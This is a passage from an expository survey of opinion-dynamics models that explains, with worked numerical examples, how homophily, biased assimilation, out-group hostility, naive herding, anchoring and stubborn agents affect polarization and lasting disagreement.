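A person may also lose interest in a source whose opinions have little in common with hers across a range of topics. In *Homophily and influence*, Polanski and Vega-Redondo (2022) fix whom each person can observe but let the weight she gives them change. People hold opinions on many issues and, for K rounds, average their opinions with those of the people they observe. They then give each of those people a weight proportional to the correlation between their two sets of opinions, or no weight if the correlation is negative. The process starts again from everyone's original opinions, but with the new weights. In equilibrium, repeating it leaves the weights unchanged.

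If people's starting opinions are uncorrelated, two people can become similar only by drawing on the same sources. Polanski and Vega-Redondo show that in equilibrium the weight that i gives to k is

aᵢₖ = aᵢᵢ × φᵢₖ,

where aᵢᵢ is the weight i gives to herself and φᵢₖ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the influences on i and on k overlap. They call this overlap the support of the link.

Suppose that people talk for only one round before they revise their weights, that i observes k but k does not observe i, and that they observe nobody in common. Their opinions then share a single source, which is k's own starting opinion. It reaches i with weight aᵢₖ, and the overlap works out as

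φᵢₖ = aᵢₖaₖₖ / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖aₖ‖),

where ‖aᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of i's squared weights. In equilibrium aᵢₖ must therefore equal itself times (aᵢᵢ/‖aᵢ‖)(aₖₖ/‖aₖ‖). If aᵢₖ is positive, ‖aᵢ‖ is larger than aᵢᵢ and the product is below 1, which is impossible. So the link must have a weight of zero. A link between groups survives only if both people also observe some third person, or if the observation is mutual.

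Losing one link can remove the support for another. In an example that Polanski and Vega-Redondo base on Twitter, people 1 and 2 follow each other, 2 also follows 3, and 3 follows 1. The link from 3 to 1 has no support, so it fades. It was the only support for the link from 2 to 3, so that link fades too. In the end, 1 and 2 each give the other half of their attention and 3 listens to nobody else, although nobody has unfollowed anyone.

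The same can happen to whole groups. If two large groups have randomly placed links between them, and each person observes only a limited number of people, a given link between the groups almost never has support. The chance that it carries any weight goes to zero as the population grows. If everyone observes their whole group, the groups may fail to influence each other even with many more links between them. For two groups of 100 whose members each observe the same number of outsiders, Polanski and Vega-Redondo's condition implies that complete segregation of influence is stable against small disturbances as long as that number is below 50/K, where K is the number of rounds of talk between revisions. With one round, each person could observe 49 outsiders, a third of everyone she observes, and the groups could still fail to influence each other. With ten rounds, the limit falls to five.

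In Golub and Jackson's model, where weights are fixed, extra ties inside groups slow agreement. In Polanski and Vega-Redondo's model, such ties can instead help a link to an outsider last, by providing the common contacts it needs.

These results describe how separate groups can fail to join. A united population need not break up, because equal attention to all is also an equilibrium when everyone observes everyone. Much therefore depends on where the population starts. The results also assume that people return to their original opinions before each new spell of talk, which Polanski and Vega-Redondo admit is a demanding assumption. Integration becomes easier if people's starting opinions partly reflect what they learned earlier.

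### Why averaging cannot polarize

Without random shocks or a media outlet, people in all these models only average one another's opinions, which keeps everyone within the original range. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2013), in *Biased assimilation, homophily, and the dynamics of polarization*, proved a further limit on what averaging with fixed weights can do. For networks in which influence runs equally both ways along each tie, they add up

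wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²

over all ties, where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the tie. They call a process polarizing if this sum, the network disagreement index, increases. Under plain averaging it can never increase from one round to the next, however homophilous the network is.

This is because any set of opinions on such a network is a sum of eigenvector patterns, each of which contributes separately to the index, in proportion to the square of its size. Averaging multiplies each pattern by its eigenvalue, which is never above 1 or below −1, so no contribution can grow.

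The proof depends on this measure of polarization, which counts only disagreement between people with a tie. Two camps at 0 and 1 with no ties between them therefore score zero. Dandekar and colleagues concede that the measure does not fully capture how people sort themselves into opposed factions, but they argue that it is more common for existing groups to become more extreme.

To get opinions that grow more extreme, they turn to biased assimilation, the habit of accepting evidence that agrees with one's view and picking holes in evidence that doesn't. In a well-known experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues, people with opposing views became more extreme after seeing the same inconclusive evidence. In the model, a person with opinion x weights her contacts' support for a position by her own support for it, raised to the power b. If she gives no separate weight to her own last opinion,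 and her contacts average m, her new opinion x′ satisfies

x′/(1 − x′) = (x/(1 − x))ᵇ × m/(1 − m).

With b = 0 this is plain averaging. Suppose two equal groups start at 0.6 and 0.4, and 75 percent of everyone's contacts are in their own group. The first group's contacts then average 0.55, and plain averaging would move the group there. With b = 1, the update multiplies the odds for the group's own opinion (1.5) by the odds for its contacts' average (1.22), which moves the group to 0.65.

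For two equal groups that start at equal distances from ½, Dandekar and colleagues found three possible outcomes. They state the thresholds in terms of the ratio of link probabilities, but the islands homophily h gives a simpler form:

| Strength of bias | Long-run opinions |
|---|---|
| b below 1 − h | Both groups at ½ |
| b between 1 − h and 1 | Fixed opinions on opposite sides of ½ |
| b of 1 or more | One group at 1, the other at 0 |

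Near the middle of the scale, each round multiplies a group's distance from ½ by about b + h, so the groups move apart if the sum is above 1. With b = 0.5 and 60 percent of contacts inside the group, h is 0.2 and the groups agree. With 90 percent inside, h is 0.8 and they settle at about 0.98 and 0.02. Homophily alone cannot polarize anyone in this model, but it can determine whether moderately biased people polarize. At b = 1, any homophily drives the groups to the two ends.

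### Distrust of other people's evidence

In the models so far, people exchange only opinions. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor 2018), they also run experiments and share the results, and one of the answers is true. They might be doctors choosing between two pills. Pill A is known to work half the time. Pill B is slightly better, but the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Doctors who think B is better prescribe it and report how often it worked. The others prescribe A and learn nothing new from it. Everyone sees all the reports, so there is no segregation in who talks to whom.

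If all the doctors trust one another's reports, they always reach consensus, usually on the truth. But Weatherall and O'Connor let trust fall with the distance d between two doctors' beliefs. A doctor who hears of a result believes that it really occurred with probability

1 − d·m·(1 − p), or zero if that is negative,

where p is the probability she gave to such a result beforehand and m is the strength of mistrust. When d·m equals 1, this comes to p, so the report tells her nothing. When d·m is larger, she becomes less confident that the result occurred than she was before she heard of it, and moves away from the reporter's view. Weatherall and O'Connor also ran the model without this backfire, so that doctors simply ignore such reports.

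They are mainly interested in the case of two unrelated questions. Doctors now measure d across both beliefs at once, so the largest possible distance is √2 instead of 1. Someone can therefore lose trust in a colleague's evidence about vaccines because they disagree about crops. Everybody keeps some influence on everybody else, and consensus follows, only if m is at most about 0.71. Above that, groups' beliefs can move so far apart that the groups stop influencing one another.

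Weatherall and O'Connor ran 1,024 simulations for each combination of settings. Stronger mistrust made polarization more common and true beliefs rarer, because doctors with false beliefs ignored the people who were testing the better pill. Beliefs on the two questions also correlated more than they would have if the doctors had judged trust separately on each. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel explain such correlations by people listening to the same others on every question, but in their model the correlations fade as people come to agree. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, whom the doctors listen to depends on their beliefs, and the correlations can last. With very strong mistrust, though, the population split into four groups, one for each combination of answers.

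*Comment on "Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization"*, a blog post, reproduced the factions with 200 agents, three questions and a simpler rule of distrust. Its author disagrees with Weatherall and O'Connor's description of the heuristic as reasonable for individuals but harmful for the community. All the agents report honestly, so distrust is a mistake about how reliable they are. A reader of the post added that if distrust stopped just short of complete disbelief, enough observations would bring everyone to the truth. Noise exposes the same weakness in bounded confidence, where even a little influence eventually undoes the result. Weatherall and O'Connor accept that distrust can be useful when some sources spread falsehoods on purpose. They present the model as showing how factions could arise without a shared ideology, and do not claim that real ones do.

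### Rejecting the other side's views

Eger (2016), in *Opinion dynamics and wisdom under out-group discrimination*, objects that models with bounded confidence or stubborn agents produce disagreement only where some people receive no information from others. He proposes instead that people move towards the opinions of their own group and away from those of the other group. Disagreement can then last even though everyone hears everyone else. A consensus can last only at an opinion that is its own opposite for everyone. On a scale from −1 to 1, where the opposite of x is −x, that opinion is 0.

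Della Lena, Merlino and Zenou (2026), in *Affective Polarization, Media Outlets, and Opinion Dynamics*, add a media outlet to this kind of hostility. If all members of a group are alike, group A's opinion follows

x_A(t+1) = a·x_A(t) − c·x_B(t) + w·θ_A,

and group B's follows the same rule with A and B exchanged. The weight a is for one's own group, c for the rejected group and w for one's outlet, and the three add up to 1. The outlet reports θ_A, which equals the truth plus any bias.

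Without an outlet, the two groups end up with equal and opposite opinions. If we reverse the sign of all of B's opinions, each group updates to an average of the two opinions with positive weights, so the ordinary theorem applies and the groups converge. Restoring B's sign puts A at some value v and B at −v. If A starts at 0.6 and B at 0.2, and each gives the other the same weight, v is 0.2, so B moves from mildly in favour to opposed, at −0.2.

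Della Lena and colleagues call long-run opinions polarized if some value separates all members of one group from all members of the other, and measure polarization by the distance between the group averages. In this example the distance is 0.4 at the start and at the end, so the groups are polarized but have not moved further apart. The distance can grow if the groups influence each other unequally. If A gives B a tenth of its attention and B gives A four tenths, v is 0.44 and the distance rises to 0.88. The groups avoid polarization only if v is exactly zero.

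Once people follow an outlet, their starting opinions stop mattering in the long run. Let a be 0.6 and both c and w be 0.2. Setting x(t+1) equal to x(t) for both groups gives

x_A = (2θ_A − θ_B)/3 and x_B = (2θ_B − θ_A)/3.

The table below shows the outcomes if the truth is 1. In the last column, people give the other group the same weight but with a positive sign.

| What the outlets report to A and B | A and B with hostility | A and B without hostility |
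|---|---|---|
| Both accurate: 1 and 1 | 0.33 and 0.33 | 1 and 1 |
| Same bias: 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Opposite biases: 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.83 and −0.17 | 1.17 and 0.83 |

With accurate outlets, hostility keeps both groups away from the truth, because each treats the other's correct opinion as a reason to believe the opposite. It doesn't polarize them here, since their positions are identical, but it can when one group has more contact with its opponents or follows its outlet less. People with more exposure to the other group, direct or indirect, end up further from the truth. Outlets with opposite biases do polarize the groups, and hostility makes the gap three times as wide as it would be without it. When both outlets err in the same direction, hostility partly cancels the error, and people end up closer to the truth than if the outlets had been accurate.

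For the same reason, greater exposure to accurate information in only one group moves the other group away from the truth, as Della Lena and colleagues prove in general. Suppose both outlets are accurate and a campaign raises A's weight on its outlet from 0.2 to 0.6, shrinking its other weights in proportion. A moves from 0.33 to 0.85, much closer to the truth, but B rejects A's improved opinion and falls from 0.33 to 0.08. If the campaign reaches both groups, both rise to 0.75.

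Correcting a biased outlet helps only under certain conditions. In the last row of the table, cutting A's bias from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers A's opinion from 0.83 to 0.77, further from the true value of 1, because hostility had already pulled A below it. If the biases are 1 and −1 instead, A is at 1.33 and B at −0.67. Cutting A's bias to 0.9 moves A to 1.27 and B to −0.63, so both become more accurate and the gap narrows. Reducing both biases together improves accuracy in both groups and lowers disagreement only if the biases are large and point in opposite directions. If they point the same way, correcting one outlet can help only when it is sufficiently more biased than the other.

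Censorship has a similar limit. A ban on opinions above a certain level lowers the average opinion of the group it affects and, through hostility, raises the average of the other. Both groups move closer to the truth only if they started on opposite sides of it. Otherwise, one group becomes more accurate and the other less.

These conclusions depend on where the scale has its zero, because moving zero changes which opinions are opposites, though it doesn't affect averaging. Della Lena and colleagues suggest that people may think in zero-sum terms, and so take the other side's praise for a policy as evidence that it harms their own side. Zero then stands for a policy with no effect. This makes sense for taxes or trade, but less sense for a factual estimate such as the number of people who will catch a disease, where no answer is the natural opposite of another.

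It is also unclear how often people move away from opinions because of who holds them. Eger cites a laboratory experiment by Takács, Flache and Mäs that found no strong evidence that people distance themselves from the opinions of someone they dislike. But the experiment excluded group identities, which are central to these models, and the researchers thought the laboratory setting might have suppressed the emotions that make people reject others' opinions elsewhere.

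## The view that separate groups herd on opposite answers

Two groups can also settle on opposite answers while listening to each other and trusting what they hear. People choosing a product, a medical treatment or a side in a dispute often look at what others chose before them, and many of those others were copying too. If people treat each choice as independent evidence, a few early choices can determine what a whole group does, and different early choices can lead another group to the opposite answer. *Network structure and naive sequential learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2020) bases a theory of disagreement and shared error on this mistake.

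### Choices made once, in order

In the model, people act one after another, once each. A question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, which are equally likely at the start. Each person gets a private signal, a number drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ² and a mean of 1 if the correct answer is 1 and −1 if it is 0. She also sees what some of her predecessors did. In the basic version, her action is the probability she assigns to answer 1.

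The model is easiest to follow in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because independent pieces of evidence then simply add up. Log-odds of 0 mean even chances, 1 means 73 percent and −1 means 27 percent. If sᵢ is the log-odds that person i's own signal implies, and aᵢ is the log-odds of her action, then

aᵢ = sᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼaⱼ,

where the sum runs over her predecessors. The link weight Mᵢⱼ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 she takes j's action at face value, and at 0 she ignores it.

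With full weights, this rule would be correct if all her predecessors had acted only on their own signals. Dasaratha and He assume that people wrongly believe their predecessors did so, an assumption taken from Eyster and Rabin's *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (2010).

### How one signal comes to count many times

This mistake, called redundancy neglect, is treating other people's choices as independent evidence even though those people copied from the same sources. If everyone sees all predecessors and every link has a weight of 1, each person's action depends on the signals as follows.

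| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 | Signal 4 | Signal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | | | | |
| Person 2 | 1 | 1 | | | |
| Person 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Person 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | |
| Person 5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Person 3 counts the first signal twice, once from person 1 and once from person 2, who had already used it. Person 4 counts it four times. From the second person on, the first signal makes up half of each person's total count.

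Suppose the first person's signal has log-odds of 1 in favour of "yes", and the next four people's signals each have log-odds of 0.4 in favour of "no". Together the five signals give "yes" a 35 percent chance. But the second person gives it 65 percent, the third 77, the fourth 92 and the fifth 99, although all four received signals favouring "no".

In *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, Eyster and Rabin (2013) define redundancy neglect more broadly. A person neglects redundancy if, for some c above zero, she raises her log-odds by at least (1 + c)x whenever her last N predecessors all raise theirs by x. They prove that if everyone does this, there is a positive probability that the population becomes completely confident in the wrong answer, however small c is.

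Avoiding the mistake can require odd behaviour. Suppose two people have each seen a first person's action, but not each other's, and a fourth person sees all three. She should add the log-odds behind the two later actions and subtract the first person's, because both later actions already include it. If the first person's log-odds are 2 and the other two people's are 0.5 each, their own signals must have been −1.5 each. The evidence totals 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = −1, so before she looks at her own signal she should lean towards "no", although everyone she has seen leans towards "yes". Eyster and Rabin call this anti-imitation, and show that rational people must do it in most natural settings other than a single line in which everyone sees everyone before them.

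Eyster and Rabin's main illustration is the use of mercury against syphilis, which lasted for over 400 years despite its lethal side effects and doubtful benefits. They model doctors who see which medicines their predecessors prescribed but not how the patients fared. In one calculation, a good medicine cures 20 percent of patients and a bad one 10 percent. A rational doctor who sees that one colleague and 31 followers all kept using a medicine should still abandon it after six failures of her own, because the followers may only have been imitating. A doctor who neglects redundancy would count those followers as 31 further successes. The example shows how such an error could last, though Eyster and Rabin concede that it is still surprisingly hard to judge whether mercury worked.

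### Paths and influence

Substituting each action into the next gives a formula that contains only the signals. If a and s are the lists of everyone's actions and signals in log-odds, and I is the identity matrix, then

a = (I − M)⁻¹s = (I + M + M² + …)s.

Each power of M covers paths of one length through the network. Person n's action is therefore the sum of bₙᵢsᵢ over all i, where bₙᵢ is the total weight of all observation paths from n back to i, and the weight of a path is the product of its link weights. In the table, person 4 has four paths back to person 1: one direct, one through 2, one through 3, and one through 3 and then 2.

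Dasaratha and He define the influence of i on n as the share of n's paths that end at i. Provided that everyone who acts late enough is influenced, at least indirectly, by somebody early, the population learns the truth in the long run if and only if each person's influence on later people shrinks to zero. Golub and Jackson's condition for averaging is similar, but it is much harder to satisfy when people act in order. A large crowd of averagers finds the truth if everyone gives equal weight to everyone else, whereas equal weights in the sequential model leave the first few people with lasting influence.

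Correct learning is fragile in this model. It fails whenever each person, with finitely many exceptions, has link weights that add up to at least 1 + ε, for some fixed ε above zero. Anyone who fully trusts two predecessors exceeds this threshold. Dasaratha and He give one example in which learning can succeed, where each person gives her immediate predecessor a weight of δ, the one before δ², and so on. Learning succeeds only if δ is exactly ½, because all earlier signals then count equally. If δ is larger, the early signals dominate, and if it is smaller, they fade before anyone can combine them.

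### Why two groups can stay apart

Now suppose people can only choose 0 or 1, and pick the answer they think is more likely. Odd-numbered people belong to one group and even-numbered people to the other. Each person sees each predecessor from her own group with probability q_s and each predecessor from the other group with a smaller probability q_d. Dasaratha and He prove that there is a positive probability that everyone in one group chooses 0 and everyone in the other chooses 1, forever. This holds for any q_d above zero, even though later people see more and more opposing choices.

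A naive observer treats each choice as evidence of the same strength, κ. If σ is 2, a private signal favors the correct answer 69 percent of the time, so κ is ln(0.69/0.31), about 0.81. Suppose q_s is 0.5, q_d is 0.25, and 20 people in each group have acted, with everyone in one group choosing one answer and everyone in the other choosing the opposite. The next person sees about ten choices from her own group and five from the other. The five opposing choices cancel five of the ten, and the remaining five give her log-odds of about 4, or 98 percent confidence in her own group's answer.

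Only an unusually strong private signal could change her choice. Even if the other group is right, the chance of such a signal is about 2 in 10,000. After 80 people, her own side's lead has doubled to ten choices, and the chance has fallen to about 2 in 100 trillion. It falls so fast that the chances for all later people add up to a finite number, which leaves a positive probability that nobody ever chooses against their own group. Confidence grows without limit on both sides. Links between the groups still influence choices, but links inside the groups grow in number at the same rate and always outweigh them.

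The theorem assumes that extremely strong signals are rare enough, as they are under a normal distribution. The groups may differ in size, but every later person must expect to see more choices from her own group than from the other. A minority of 20 percent could therefore keep herding on the opposite answer only if links inside groups were more than four times as likely as links between them. The theorem shows only that a permanent split can happen, not how often it does.

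### Why finer actions bring agreement

If people report probabilities instead of making a yes-or-no choice, the split cannot last. Take two groups that alternate as before, with link weights of 0.9 within groups and 0.1 between them. The first member of group A reports 0.88. The first member of group B sees this report but has contrary evidence, and reports 0.27. To isolate the effect of imitation, suppose all later private signals are neutral.

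| Member of each group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Second | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| Third | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| Fourth | 0.997 | 0.33 |
| Fifth | above 0.9999 | 0.44 |
| Sixth | above 0.9999 | 0.85 |
| Seventh | above 0.9999 | 0.999 |

Group B keeps its answer for five turns. But redundancy neglect makes group A more and more certain, and because its members can express that certainty, even a tenth of the weight is eventually enough to change B's answer. If members could choose only "yes" or "no", a choice made with 99.99 percent confidence would count for no more than one made with 60 percent. Dasaratha and He prove that with continuous actions, both groups always end up certain of the same answer, however weak the links between them.

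Letting just one group report probabilities is enough to prevent the groups from settling on opposite answers. In an earlier draft, Dasaratha and He (2017) had one group report probabilities while the other made yes-or-no choices, and found that the second group always follows the first once the first settles on an answer. Groups are therefore more likely to disagree in this way over purchases, votes and treatments, where people see only what others chose, than over forecasts published as probabilities.

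### Shared error or disagreement

Agreement does not make the groups right. With continuous actions, the probability that everyone becomes certain of the wrong answer is

Φ(−(1/σ)√((ζ + 1)/(ζ − 1))),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and ζ is the factor by which the number of paths back to an early person eventually grows with each new person. For two groups, ζ is the positive solution of ζ² = q_dζ + 1 + q_s, where q_s and q_d are now the link weights inside and between groups. If σ is 2, a person acting alone is wrong 31 percent of the time, and the formula gives these results:

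| Weight inside groups | Weight between groups | Chance that everyone ends up wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 13% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% |

Stronger links of either kind make shared error more likely, and links between groups raise the risk more than links within them. In a dense network, early actions resemble one another because they are based on the same few signals, and later people mistake the resemblance for confirmation. Weaker links slow the spread of early opinions and leave time for independent evidence. Density affects the risk much more than segregation does. Cutting links between groups without replacing them lowers the risk from 13 to 7 percent, while moving attention from the other group to one's own, without changing the total, lowers it only to 12 percent.

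Sparse networks are worse for people who act early. With a weight of 0.1 on every link, the fifth person is wrong 24 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent if all weights are 1. By the tenth person, the lower weight produces fewer errors, 14 percent compared with 19 percent. Dasaratha and He's companion study, *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019), tested the effect of density on human subjects.

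A link weight below 1 can also mean that people underestimate the quality of others' signals, which partly offsets their failure to notice copying. Rational people may benefit from a similar mistake. *The Social Learning Barrier* (2025) reports a result by Arieli and colleagues that people are less likely to herd on the wrong action if they mildly underrate others' private information.

Segregation thus makes lasting disagreement more likely but lowers the risk that everyone is wrong, since one of two groups that settle on opposite answers must be right. Dasaratha and He derive the lower risk of shared error in a version of the model with continuous actions and the permanent split in one with yes-or-no choices, so their results don't determine how much disagreement a society would have to accept to reduce the risk of shared error by a given amount.

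### Two kinds of naive learning

People who average their contacts' opinions also fail to allow for repetition, but with different effects. Suppose someone with no evidence of her own sees five people who are each 60 percent sure. If she averages their opinions, she will also be 60 percent sure. If she treats them as five independent sources, she multiplies their odds of 1.5 and becomes 88 percent sure.

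An averager's weights add up to 1, while a sequential learner's can add up to more, so in the sequential model redundancy neglect inflates confidence as well as giving some people too much influence. Denser networks don't change the accuracy of averaging in large populations, but they make sequential learners more likely to be wrong.

Dasaratha and He show that their framework includes ordinary averaging as a special case. They replace each round of conversation with a new block of people, with one person for each member of the original network. Only the first block receives signals, and everyone in a later block observes the previous block with weights that add up to 1. The two kinds of naive learning therefore differ in these weights and in when evidence arrives, as well as in whether the same people speak again.

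Which model applies depends on the kind of decision. Dasaratha and He expect their model to fit best where people decide at different times, cannot easily reverse their decisions, and have a network too complex for them to trace where information came from. Averaging is more natural for friends who keep discussing the same question. Repeated surveys could help distinguish the two models. If groups are herding, each new cohort should be more confident than the last, and the gap between the groups can widen instead of closing.

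### Bayesian learners in the same position

Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, studied Bayesian learners who also act once, in order, and choose between two actions. Their main theorem is that the probability of a person choosing correctly tends to 1 as more people act, if two conditions hold. First, private signals must be unbounded, meaning that an arbitrarily strong signal in either direction is always possible, as with normally distributed signals. Second, no fixed group of early people may remain the only ones whom an endless stream of later people observe.

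A Bayesian can always do at least as well as someone she observes by copying that person. If signals are unbounded, she can do strictly better by following her own signal whenever it is strong enough. These improvements accumulate as long as people keep seeing recent choices. The theorem even covers two groups that never see each other. They end up agreeing because each finds the truth separately.

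The theorem also applies to the partly segregated network on which Dasaratha and He's naive groups can disagree forever. Segregation and coarse choices therefore cannot cause this disagreement without redundancy neglect. A Bayesian knows that a long run of identical choices may be mostly copies, so a strong contrary signal can still change her mind, and when it does, others learn from the change.

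If signals have limited strength, even rational people can herd on the wrong answer. Acemoglu and colleagues show that learning then fails on most common networks, including the one where everyone sees all earlier choices. Two completely segregated groups of Bayesians could therefore herd on opposite answers if their first few signals happened to differ. Learning can still succeed if a few people, chosen at random and less and less often, act without seeing anyone else's choice, because their choices keep adding new information.

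A denser network can therefore make people less accurate even when none of them is naive. Noguchi, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Information Aggregation and Social Networks*, give an example with three Bayesians whose signals are each right 90 percent of the time. The third person sees the choices of the other two. If the second chooses without seeing the first's choice, the third can infer both signals and chooses correctly 97.2 percent of the time. If the second does see the first's choice, she sometimes copies it, which hides her own signal, and the third person's accuracy falls to 93.6 percent.

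But more links can also help Bayesians. If some signals are much stronger than others, a person who breaks a long run of identical choices reveals that she has strong evidence, but only to those who saw the run. Noguchi and colleagues find that sparse networks tend to do better when strong signals are rare and ordinary ones are accurate, while dense networks tend to do better when strong signals are more common and ordinary ones less accurate. Poor decisions in a dense network therefore don't show that people neglect redundancy unless we also know how well Bayesians would have done with the same signals.

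## The view that people hold on to their first opinions

People who herd soon act against their own evidence. Disagreement could also last because people do the opposite, listening to others but repeatedly returning to their first opinions. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a rule of this kind in 1990. They later wrote, in a passage that Banerjee and Compte quote, that DeGroot's averaging and its predecessors "did not provide an adequate account of settled patterns of disagreement".

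### The Friedkin–Johnsen rule

Under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, each person averages her contacts' opinions as before, but in every round she also gives some weight to her own first opinion:

yᵢ(t+1) = mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) Σⱼ Tᵢⱼyⱼ(t).

Here xᵢ is person i's first opinion, yⱼ(t) is person j's opinion in round t, and Tᵢⱼ is the share of attention person i gives to person j. The anchoring weight mᵢ is 0 for a plain averager and 1 for someone who listens to nobody.

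Opinions settle because the first term never changes. A person's opinion moves only if her contacts' opinions moved in the previous round, and then only by a share 1 − mᵢ of their movement. If everyone has an anchoring weight of 0.1, the largest change in anyone's opinion shrinks by at least a tenth each round, and after 44 rounds it is below 1 percent of its initial size.

Suppose everyone settled on the same value c. Each person's opinion would have to satisfy c = mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)c, and for anyone with an anchoring weight mᵢ above zero, this is true only if xᵢ = c. Two anchored people with different first opinions therefore rule out consensus, even if everyone else is a plain averager. If only one person is anchored, everyone in a connected network ends up at that person's first opinion.

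Segregation affects how much disagreement remains. For two equal groups with islands homophily h, in which everyone has the same anchoring weight m, the gap between the group averages settles at

m / (1 − (1 − m)h)

times its original size.

| Contacts inside own group | Gap that remains if m = 0.01 | Gap that remains if m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 10% |
| 60% | 1% | 12% |
| 90% | 5% | 36% |
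| 99% | 34% | 85% |
| 99.9% | 83% | 98% |

Under plain averaging, every gap in the table would eventually close. If people hold on to their first opinions, a gap that has nearly stopped shrinking, like the one in the Iraq polls, no longer implies that the two sides hardly ever talk. Opinions also settle sooner. With 99 percent of contacts inside the group and m at 0.1, the groups complete 99 percent of their movement in 37 rounds, compared with 228 under plain averaging.

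Opolot (2019), in *Prejudice, group cohesion and the dynamics of disagreement*, reaches the same conclusion for more general networks: cohesive groups enlarge disagreement but are not its primary source. Opolot derives the rule from two competing motives. Each person wants to agree with her contacts but also to stay true to a fixed prejudice xᵢ, and so chooses the opinion yᵢ that minimises

(1 − mᵢ) Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(yⱼ − yᵢ)² + mᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ)².

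The solution is the Friedkin–Johnsen rule. Because strongly prejudiced people make up their minds quickly, Opolot argues that prolonging a campaign wastes money unless it changes their prejudices. More contact between groups might help in two ways, since there is some evidence that it also weakens prejudice.

The disagreement is permanent only if people's anchors stay fixed at their first opinions. If two people with anchoring weights of 0.1 listen only to each other, and each person's anchor moves 1 percent of the way towards her current opinion every round, their disagreement halves about every 73 rounds and eventually disappears. Opolot assumes that prejudices change much more slowly than opinions, which is enough for disagreement to last a long time but not forever.

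Another difficulty is that the Friedkin–Johnsen rule can fit almost any final gap if one is free to choose m. Surveys that follow the same people over time would test it more strictly. If two people have the same opinion today and hear the same things from their contacts, plain averaging predicts that they will still agree tomorrow, while the Friedkin–Johnsen rule predicts that each will move back towards her first opinion.

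### A few people who never change their minds

An anchored person behaves as if she had an extra contact who always repeated her first opinion. In *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, such contacts are separate members of the network, called stubborn agents, who never change their opinions. They might be media outlets or party leaders. Everyone else is a regular agent, who meets one contact at a time, at random, and moves a fraction θ of the way towards that contact's opinion.

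If two stubborn agents with different opinions influence a regular agent, even through intermediaries, her opinion never settles. In the earlier example of a person who moves halfway towards either 0 or 1 at each meeting, with equal odds, her opinion is in the long run equally likely to be anywhere between the two. If she moves a tenth of the way instead, her opinion still averages 0.5 over time, but its standard deviation is only about 0.11. In general, if she moves a fraction θ of the way, the variance is θ/(4(2 − θ)), so the opinions of people who react less to each meeting fluctuate less.

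The regular agents' first opinions make no difference in the long run. This is easiest to see when θ is 1, so that people adopt the opinion of whomever they meet. One can then trace someone's opinion back to the person she last met, then to the person whom that person had last met, and so on. This is a random walk through the network, and given enough time it ends at a stubborn agent. The probability that it ends at a particular stubborn agent is that agent's share in her average opinion. The same shares apply for smaller values of θ.

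In a line of four people, the two at the ends are stubborn agents, one with opinion 0 and the other with opinion 1. Over time, the opinion of the regular agent next to the stubborn 0 averages 1/3, and that of the regular agent next to the stubborn 1 averages 2/3. Each regular agent's average is the mean of her two neighbours' averages.

The network determines whether stubborn agents divide the population or give everyone nearly the same mixture of their opinions. Suppose there are two equal groups, and everyone has 1 percent of their meetings with their own group's stubborn agent, who holds opinion 0 in one group and opinion 1 in the other. If another 20 percent of meetings are with members of the other group, the groups' average opinions are 0.49 and 0.51. If only 0.1 percent of meetings are with the other group, the averages are 0.08 and 0.92.

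In *Opinion fluctuations and persistent disagreement in social networks*, Acemoglu, Como and colleagues call a large network highly fluid if a random walk's position becomes nearly independent of its starting point long before the walk is likely to reach a stubborn agent. In such a network, nearly all regular agents have almost the same average opinion, and their opinions fluctuate by almost the same amount. Many standard random networks are highly fluid as long as few links lead to stubborn agents. But agents with the same average opinion can still disagree at any given moment, because their opinions may fluctuate almost independently.

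This explanation of lasting disagreement depends on some people never changing their opinions at all. Acemoglu and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them with Ali ParandehGheibi on nearly stubborn agents, who give others' opinions a very small weight. If agents are only nearly stubborn, the whole society still reaches a consensus, although these agents have more influence on it than others do. A party leader who moves very slowly can therefore delay the end of disagreement but not prevent it.

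### Why mishearing upsets plain averaging

In the models discussed so far, people hold on to their first opinions because of prejudice or stubbornness. In *Consensus and Disagreement*, Banerjee and Compte argue that people who only want to be accurate should also hold on to theirs, because they don't hear one another perfectly.

In their model, person i hears her contacts' average opinion plus an error ξᵢ, which stays the same in every round. The error might come from her reading a slant into what others say, or from others slanting what they say. Under plain averaging, almost any such errors make all opinions drift without limit.

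Suppose two people start at 1 and −1, each hears the other's opinion as 0.05 higher than it is, and each moves halfway towards what she hears. After one round they are both at 0.025. They now agree, but each thinks the other is at 0.075 and moves up by another 0.025. The same happens in every later round, so after 1,000 rounds they are both at 25. On a scale with fixed ends, they would be stuck at the top.

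One person's error is enough to start the drift. Every time the others catch up with her, she again hears their opinions as further along than they are and moves ahead. The drift stops only if people's errors, weighted by influence and by how fast each person updates, cancel exactly.

One anchored person also stops it, because she keeps pulling everyone back toward her first opinion. But if no one else is anchored, everyone's final opinion depends only on her first opinion and the errors. In the example, if the person who starts at 1 has an anchoring weight of 0.1 and the person who starts at −1 has none, they end up at 1.9 and 1.95 respectively, and the second person's evidence has no effect.

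### The two-person case

Now let both people anchor, with weights m₁ and m₂. Banerjee and Compte show that the first person's final opinion is

y₁ = p₁x₁ + (1 − p₁)(x₂ + E₁),

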